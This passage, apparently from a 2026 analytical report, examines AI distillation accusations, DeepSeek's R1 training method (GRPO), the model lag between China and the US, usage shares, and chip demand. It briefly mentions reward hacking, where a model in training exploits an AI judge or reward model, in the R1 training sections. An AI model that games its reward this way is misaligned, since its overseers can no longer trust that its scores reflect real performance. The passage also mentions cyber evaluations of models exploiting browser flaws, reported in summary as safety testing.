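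People in Washington have conflated these accusations. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack in early 2025 "to create its model R1". He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, but such data can come from anywhere, including the web. Mahmood also noted that Google had accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, so Hassabis may have known of evidence he did not discuss in public.

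Anthropic's post also drew objections from people who accepted its facts. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the post in a years-old debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected to the phrase "distillation attacks". According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), notes on one of his essays, Lambert argued that the phrase lumps a technique every laboratory uses together with real abuses, such as faking an identity or tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. He warned that this confusion was already shaping bills in Congress that would affect American companies.

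American companies now learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began fine-tuning it on examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot allows K2.5's outputs to be used this way, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it for their models. Inkling isn't de novo either by the standard Hassabis applied to R1.

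### How far copying can carry a follower

How much Chinese labs could gain from access to American models depends partly on how much distillation can transfer. In the original technique, which three Google researchers described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "big" a 60% chance and "large" a 35% chance, the student learns both numbers. A company that can only send questions to a rival's chatbot usually sees just the chosen word, so it gets less information than the original technique provides. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written.

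Even this weaker version works very well. DeepSeek took an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another only on R1's examples. The first solved 47.0% of the AIME problems and the second 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. A lab that trains on a stronger model's examples can thus get most of that model's performance with much less computing. But the second copy scored lower than R1 on all five tests for which DeepSeek published both scores, and on some the gap was wider than on AIME. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%.

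An argument from research on imitation, such as training a self-driving car on recordings of human drivers, suggests that copies should do much worse than this on long tasks. Suppose the student has a small chance *e* of departing from what its teacher would do at each step. It stays on the teacher's path for all *T* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one departure is

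1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*

With *e* = 0.001, this is about 9.5% for *T* = 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. A student that is right 99.9% of the time would therefore look excellent in a short conversation but usually stray from its teacher in a long project.

The formula assumes that the chance of departing is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before. Real models can do worse, because a student that has strayed faces situations its teacher's examples never covered, which makes a second mistake more likely. They can also do better if they correct their mistakes. If a student off the path has a chance *c* of getting back at each step, then over a long task it spends a share *e*/(*e* + *c*) of its time off the path. With *e* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.1, that share is about 1%, however long the task is.

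A copy can also depart from its teacher's path and still reach the right answer, because there are usually many ways to solve a problem. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. If each token were a step with a 0.1% chance of departure, a copy would almost certainly stray on any problem of that length. Yet the copy DeepSeek made solved nearly three quarters of the AIME problems. A copy can match its teacher's benchmark scores while behaving differently. The argument is more worrying for tasks where a mistake is hard to notice or undo.

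Commentators disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic wrote that the advances of the three companies it accused depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Anthropic also supports export controls, and argued in the same post that the distillation attacks strengthen the case for them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls another model's outputs a fantastic way to start training a model to reason, but not the main source of Chinese progress, and predicts that Chinese labs would not suffer much if they lost access to them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies. It cites ByteDance, which Hassabis considered the most capable Chinese developer, as a company with excellent data of its own.

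No one has settled this with a controlled comparison, and Taboga treats the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved. The question may also matter less now. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a follower no longer needs Claude or GPT. Still, a company that only copies can follow quickly but can't get ahead, because it has to wait for someone else to build the better model. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

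### How DeepSeek taught R1 to reason

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. The company took V3's base model, which could only continue text, and trained it purely by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions. It instructed the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.

A simple program provided the reward. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of tests. The model received a second reward for putting its reasoning between the markers. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model as the judge, because a model in training tends to find wrong answers that the judge scores highly, which is called reward hacking.

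Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell whether an answer is better than expected. The 2017 OpenAI algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model for this, often as large as the first. DeepSeek used its own method, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which needs no second model. The system writes a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets a score called its advantage,

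*A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*

where *r* is the answer's reward, *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and ignore the reward for the markers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so the model learns a lot from a rare success. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that question. The problems therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not every time.

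The full method also keeps the model from changing too abruptly. For each answer, training tries to increase

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function replaces *ρ* with the nearest value between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. With *A* = 1.7 and *ε* = 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% more likely brings no further gain. *D* measures how much the model differs from an earlier copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for that difference. DeepSeek set *β* to only 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps so that the model could keep changing.

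Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's score on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training, the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning, usually where it was reconsidering a step.

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to fix this:

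1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a clear, conversational style, and fine-tuned V3's base model on the result.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added the 200,000 examples of other tasks and fine-tuned V3's base model on the whole set.
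4. It finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, it also used models that predict which answers people will find helpful and harmless. DeepSeek stopped there because longer training on such predictions led to reward hacking.

The table gives the scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often another AI model rates an answer above a rival's.

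| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

These scores matter to the distillation dispute because R1 solved hardly more of the AIME problems than R1-Zero, whose training after V3 included no worked solutions. So even if DeepSeek had used some of OpenAI's answers in the later stages of R1's training, they would mainly have improved its writing and conversation. Programming is a partial exception, since R1's rating on the competition site Codeforces rose from 1,444 to 2,029 over the four stages.

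All this assumes that DeepSeek described R1-Zero's training honestly. As a check that others can repeat, DeepSeek applied the same method to a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, and 18.1% on the 2025 competition, compared with 4.6%. The gains are far smaller than R1-Zero's, but they can't be due to o1.

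### What was new in R1

OpenAI had the main idea first. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. But it did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data, so other researchers knew that the approach worked but not how to do it. Many guessed that o1 relied on an elaborate search or on a second model that graded each step of its reasoning.

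DeepSeek showed that neither process reward models nor Monte Carlo tree search was necessary to train a reasoning model. It reported that it had tried both and that their difficulties outweighed their benefits at scale. Publishing these failures can save other laboratories months of work.

Some of R1's methods were older. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematics in early 2024. That November, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published Tülu 3, a model trained partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But the institute used this method only as a final step, after extensive fine-tuning on examples. DeepSeek's new result was that a strong base model could learn long, self-correcting reasoning from the rewards alone.

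GRPO was a modest advance. When DeepSeek compared it with OpenAI's older algorithm on mathematics problems, GRPO did considerably better at first, but the gap nearly closed once DeepSeek tuned one of the older algorithm's settings. GRPO's advantage is that it needs less compute and is easier to use.

That was enough to make it popular. ByteDance and Alibaba both published modified versions in 2025. Sun told Scientific American that almost all research that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way, and Tunstall said R1 had "kick-started a revolution". *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted at the time that R1's licence also allowed developers to train other models on its outputs.

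R1 was therefore new as public science but not as a product, since OpenAI had released o1 several months earlier. That head start was more important than R1's scientific novelty for investors and governments trying to judge which country led in AI. But R1 was probably more useful than o1 to researchers outside OpenAI, because they could study and rebuild it.

### Chinese work since R1

"Innovate beyond the frontier" could mean giving a model an ability that no other model has, or inventing a method that the leading laboratories then have to adopt. The second meaning is closer to Hassabis's own example of "a new transformer". Dataconomy reports that in his CNBC interview he contrasted this kind of scientific innovation with the engineering skill he acknowledged China already had.

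DeepSeek's best-known later invention, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released in September 2025, is a good test. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons in each layer. Sparse Attention first uses a small component, which takes little compute, to estimate which earlier tokens matter. The main part of the model then compares each token only with the 2,048 rated most important, which cuts its comparisons to about 200 million. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as before, and it cut its prices by more than half.

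This was useful work, and Zhipu, another Chinese company, built the technique into its own GLM-5 model. But it made existing abilities cheaper without adding a new one, and OpenAI had published an earlier form of sparse attention in 2019. V4, which DeepSeek released in 2026, extends this approach by also compressing groups of earlier tokens into single entries, which makes it practical to work with texts of up to a million tokens. Google's Gemini could already read texts of that length in early 2024.

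Hassabis's claim about abilities has held up well. It is hard to name an important new ability that appeared first in a Chinese language model, either before he spoke or in the months since. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that this is to be expected, because most notable innovations, including reasoning models, have come from the organisations with the most computing power. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, which helps them attract talent. Computing power and pay explain the pattern better than the "mentality issue" Hassabis suggested, so the pattern could change if Chinese labs had more chips and money.

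His claim is weaker on methods. DeepSeek's ways of balancing work among a model's experts, reducing the memory a model uses and training it to reason have all spread well beyond the company. The leading American companies publish much less than they used to, so outsiders can't tell how many of their recent advances came from DeepSeek's papers.

The transformer is also a standard that almost no research could meet quickly. In 2017, Google's researchers presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and people took several years to see how much it could do. Hassabis was judging Chinese research from the previous year or two. If one of those papers turns out to be as important, it would probably still have looked like clever engineering in January 2026.

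## How far Chinese models trailed and how widely they were used

Hassabis's estimate of a six-month gap was about right for January 2026. A year earlier, R1 was only about four months behind the first American model of similar quality. Yet in the week DeepSeek released it, senior people in the industry still put the American lead at a year or more, so part of the reaction to R1 was a correction they needed to make.

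### How far R1 was behind o1

To measure a lag, one picks a level of ability, finds the day the leader first reached it, and counts the days until the follower did. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after o1. The companies published these scores:

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Graduate-level science questions |
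|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

In mathematics, DeepSeek took less than seven weeks to match the best model OpenAI had on sale, but on the science questions it still hadn't matched o1-preview after more than four months.

A composite index averages over such differences. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes a Progress Index that scores old and new models on one scale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used it to measure how far open-weight models trailed. For each model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a proprietary model on public sale had an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. R1 trailed by 130 days, counted from OpenAI's release of o1-preview.

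All these lags compare publicly available models. OpenAI had published strong scores for the full o1 in September 2024, when it was selling only the preview. On 20 December, a month before R1, it announced the stronger o3, which it did not release until April 2025. DeepSeek had unreleased models too, since it used an early member of the R1 series to help train V3. Outsiders use release dates because they rarely know when a laboratory first had a working model. Release dates understate the American lead if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do.

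### Whether a correction was due

Several well-informed people put a number on the gap, and their numbers differ by a factor of four.

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, the week of R1's release | Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet | America probably "a year-plus" ahead |
| 29 January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | V3 close to American models seven to ten months older |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI | China three months behind in some core technologies |
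| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Chinese labs perhaps six months behind |

They weren't all estimating the same thing. Amodei's estimate was for V3, not R1. Lee's three months applied only to certain technologies, and he thought China was ahead in some others. Each of them also worked for a company with a stake in how people saw the race.

Amodei's range for V3 agrees with a later measurement. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, compared open-weight and proprietary models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released 9.8 months earlier. So Porat's estimate of the lag was only slightly too long for what DeepSeek had shown by the end of 2024. Less than four weeks later, R1 cut the lag to about four months.

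Anyone who had believed in a one-year lead thus had good reason to cut that estimate by about eight months. People who decided that China had drawn level cut it by twelve, 50% more than the evidence supported. Both groups changed their minds in the same week, but Hassabis's word "overreaction" fits only the second.

There was also some reason to expect the gap to widen again, because R1 arrived before American companies had spent much on training reasoning models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models were closest to the frontier around the time of R1.

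### The year after R1

DeepSeek lost ground in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, except for o1's, which comes from its separate list of record-setting models.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Score | Best American model then on sale | Score | Difference |
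|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 | 3.3 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 | 5.0 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 5.3 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 9.4 |

DeepSeek's best score rose by about five points over the year, while the best American score rose by about eleven. Each score is uncertain by at least two or three points, so the small gaps in the middle of the table mean little, but the last gap is much larger than the first. The highest-scoring American model in December was a Gemini model from Hassabis's laboratory.

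Other Chinese companies had caught up with DeepSeek by then. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek's models and reported in September that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, after testing Kimi K2 Thinking, it judged the model the most capable from China yet, though still behind the leading American models.

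Epoch calculates the lag for each day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model's score that day. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 onwards, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

By this rule, Chinese models trailed American ones by about nine months on 20 January 2026, the day Hassabis spoke in Davos, because none had yet passed o3, which was released in April 2025. But small changes in the scores can shift this estimate by months. In a later version of the index, which Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models, V3.2 scores 146.5 instead of 144.6. That is less than a point below o3, so V3.2 counts as its equal, and the lag on the same day falls to between five and a half and a little over seven months,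 depending on which American model counts as the next step up.

Hassabis's estimate of six months falls towards the lower end of that range. He may also have had different models in mind, since he singled out ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed. Most measurements of Chinese progress rely on open-weight models because nearly all the other leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

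Stanford's AI Index for 2025 measured distance in points instead of months, and found a much narrower gap. It used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model's rating was 9.26% higher than the best Chinese model's. By February 2025, the month after R1, the difference was 1.70%, or about 23 points on ratings near 1,380. On this scale a lead of *D* points means that the odds of winning a vote are

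10^(*D*/400) to 1

so a lead of 23 points wins about 53% of the votes. Most people could hardly have noticed the difference. But they were mainly asking everyday questions, which many models answer well, so their votes say little about who was ahead on hard problems.

### Why the same model can be two or eight months behind

The two methods gave very different results for DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found it level with a model Anthropic had released 2.2 months earlier, the smallest gap recorded for any leading open-weight model. CAISI tested V4 Pro and put it eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) released that June, the gap was 3.4 months on the index and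 about six in CAISI's comparison.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the agency arrives at its figures. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A model whose ability is 400 points above the task's difficulty has ten-to-one odds of solving it, or about a 91% chance. Chatbot Arena uses the same arithmetic to rate models against each other. This method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests. A hard task that few models solve gives CAISI more information about the best models than an easy task that all of them solve.

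The choice of tests then matters more than the formula. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models include these:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software | yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
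| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's code | yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | no | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

All three models score close to full marks on the mathematics questions, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the last test, which CAISI wrote and kept private. Zhipu had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on this private test.

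Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or because the answers are on the web, and this would inflate their models' scores on public tests. The same pattern appeared across more models in the LessWrong analysis, where open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4–6 months on nine public ones. Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on the browser test, whose tasks are public. That test is long and difficult, like the private programming test, and the Chinese models may be weaker at long, difficult work.

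CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it took care to make this comparison fair. It used the settings Zhipu recommended, including a prompt that raised the model's mathematics scores, and reproduced two of Zhipu's own results to rule out mistakes in its set-up. It also switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The comparison therefore measures ability, and customers who encounter those safeguards may see a smaller difference.

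Another disagreement comes from whether the gap is measured in index points or in months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated for Epoch that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and eight index points since January 2026. Those two numbers look inconsistent, because the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months.

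They can both be right because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best American score stays at 150 for a long time and then jumps to 158. A Chinese model that scores 150 a month later is eight points behind but only one month behind, because it would have matched the best American model just before the jump. The lag in months measures the time since the leader passed the follower's score, regardless of how many points the leader has gained since.

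Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found almost the same lag with a different method. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model can do a twelve-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours.

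### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Until July 2026, many people in Washington and the American AI industry took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline referred to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1.

K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ranked first for building websites in a blind vote by developers. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

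K3 was not cheap in the way R1 had been. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while its previous model, K2.6, had cost $4 for output. K3 also used about twice as many tokens as the typical model tested. Taboga therefore compares what it cost to run the whole Intelligence Index on each model, which takes both the price and the number of tokens into account:

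| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

When DeepSeek released R1, it charged about a twenty-seventh of o1's price. DeepSeek stayed at the cheap end of the market, with V4 Pro costing 4 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 94 cents for K3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 cost 29% less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol but was half as fast.

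Estimates of K3's lag ranged from weeks to half a year. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts said it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator who publishes as thezvi, thought in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind and guessed six, because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Raschka measured 95 days between the release of GPT-5.5 and the release of K3's weights on 27 July. K3 was already available through Moonshot eleven days earlier, and counting to that date gives 84 days.

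K3 looked much weaker on computer security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a test with 41 flaws in browser software, those American models took full control of the program in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. This preliminary test covered one skill with few tasks, so it does not measure an overall lag, but it does show that a model ranked third on a general index can still be far behind in a particular field.

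Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October. The next day, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version, in which 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro fell behind GPT-6 Astra on the new version, scoring 46 to its 57, and the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis had also changed several of the tests, so the private questions and answers don't account for all of that increase.

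The newest measurement is Raschka's, for 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before that date, so the lag was about three months, half of what Hassabis estimated in January. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and a lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model. Raschka's figures for new releases are therefore shorter than an average over all days, such as Epoch's.

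On this measure, the lag of Chinese open-weight models fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Security tests also show a shrinking lag. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026. K3.1 Pro then matched a model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Because K3.1 Pro scored so differently on the two versions of the Intelligence Index, three months is probably at the short end of the range other methods would show.

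### Who used Chinese models

A model can be months behind and still take customers from the leader if it is good enough and cheap. The most detailed public usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Taboga uses them to estimate how many tokens went through OpenRouter in three separate weeks, and how many went to closed models from the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column covers all other models.

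| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The first week began on the day of R1's release, and Hassabis spoke in Davos during the second. The four companies' share barely changed in the year between them. If people feared in January 2025 that free Chinese models would quickly replace American ones, Hassabis had good grounds in these figures for calling that an overreaction.

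Six months later the share had fallen to 23%. Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in that time, but use of everything else grew more than fifteenfold. Hassabis could not have known this in January, and it makes the fear of Chinese competition look more reasonable than it did then. K3 came out only four days before the last week began, so it can't be the cause of the fall.

The other 77% includes open-weight models from American and European companies and closed models from firms outside the four, but Chinese models seem to account for most of it. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

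However, OpenRouter is a poor sample of global AI use. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek's own app, and every company that buys directly from a developer. Its customers chose a service designed for easy switching between models, so they probably care more about price than most AI users do.

Token share also differs from revenue share, so a company can lose most of the traffic on a marketplace like OpenRouter and keep most of the revenue. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If the four American companies had charged that closed price in July 2026 and everyone else the open price, the four would have taken about 70% of the spending with 23% of the tokens. This is only a rough guide, because prices have changed since the study.

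The same study found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance, and estimated that the world could save some $25 billion a year by using them more. Most customers evidently had reasons to keep paying for closed models. A company that has built its software around one model has to test and adjust all of it when switching to another, and it may want a supplier it can hold to a contract. Companies can still decide to switch if the savings are large. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

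Surveys show a more even split between open and closed models than OpenRouter's data does. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. The survey counted open models from every country, and it counted developers who had tried a model once the same as those who used it heavily every day.

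### American open-weight models

American companies also responded by giving models away. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Nvidia published its Nemotron models, some with their training data and methods. Taboga also counts Google's Gemma models as part of this response, but Google launched that series in early 2024, almost a year before R1.

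These models have mostly been weaker than the Chinese ones. The larger version of gpt-oss scored 139.6 on Epoch's index, about the same as R1, which came out nearly seven months earlier. By the time gpt-oss was released, Alibaba's Qwen3 had already reached 145.3. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists ten key open-weight releases from R1 to August 2026. Chinese companies made nine of them, and the tenth is gpt-oss. Most of the list's entries from before R1 came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

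Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December 2026, is now the best American open-weight model. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, and so about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which means the United States trails China in open-weight models.

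## Whether advanced chips came to matter less

DeepSeek reported training a leading model on H800s, which Nvidia had deliberately made worse than its best chips. Investors concluded that the world would need fewer advanced accelerators, and critics of American policy concluded that the export controls on them had failed. Demand for chips has kept rising since then, so the investors have been wrong so far. The critics' case is harder to judge, but R1 was poor evidence for it, because Nvidia could still legally sell the H800 to China for most of 2023.

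### The investors' argument

In Paris, Hassabis also rejected the idea that DeepSeek had upended the economics of AI development, Sun and Mackenzie reported. Few of the people who sold Nvidia's shares wrote out their reasoning, but it needs something like these steps:

1. DeepSeek trained and ran a model close to the frontier with a small fraction of the usual computing.
2. Other companies could copy its methods.
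3. AI companies would therefore need fewer accelerators for each model they trained and each answer they sold.
4. They would not train and sell enough extra AI to make up the difference.
5. So they would buy fewer accelerators than Nvidia's shareholders had been counting on.

Newspapers exaggerated the first step, but V3 and R1 were in fact cheap. The second step was also true, since DeepSeek had published its methods and other laboratories soon used them. The third follows from the first two. The fourth was wrong, and investors had less evidence for it than for any of the others.

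The prediction that advanced chips would matter less was wrong about training. As Amodei had said at the time, companies spend what they save on better models. A company that kept the savings would fall behind. Chinese companies also put their savings into better models. At one byte per parameter, a copy of R1 needs nine 80-gigabyte chips, while a copy of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released eighteen months later, would need 35.

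For the use of models, Taboga gives two reasons. Cheaper tokens led people to use more of them, and companies moved towards reasoning models and agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps), which need more tokens per task.

### The Jevons paradox in numbers

Satya Nadella responded to the crash by citing the Jevons paradox, a claim about how much more people use something when its price falls. Suppose developers use 1 trillion tokens a week at $10 per million tokens, spending $10 million. If the price falls to $1, their use must grow more than tenfold for spending to rise. At 5 trillion tokens a week, spending halves to $5 million, and at 20 trillion it doubles to $20 million.

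Economists describe this response with a number called the price elasticity of demand, *η*. In the simplest model, use is proportional to *P*^(−*η*), where *P* is the price. A tenfold price cut then multiplies use by 10^*η* and spending by 10^(*η* − 1):

| Elasticity | Use multiplies by | Spending multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 2 |

So the paradox occurs only if the elasticity is above 1. For most everyday goods, it is lower. If salt cost a tenth as much, hardly anyone would eat ten times more of it.

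Nvidia's sales depend on how many chips AI use requires, which can differ from how much people spend on tokens. If better methods cut the chip time per token to a tenth, use must grow more than tenfold for chip demand to rise. But if the price falls because sellers accept a smaller profit, each token takes as much chip time as before, and any increase in use requires more chips. Some of the price cuts after R1 were probably of this kind, because OpenAI had set o1's price when it had almost no competition.

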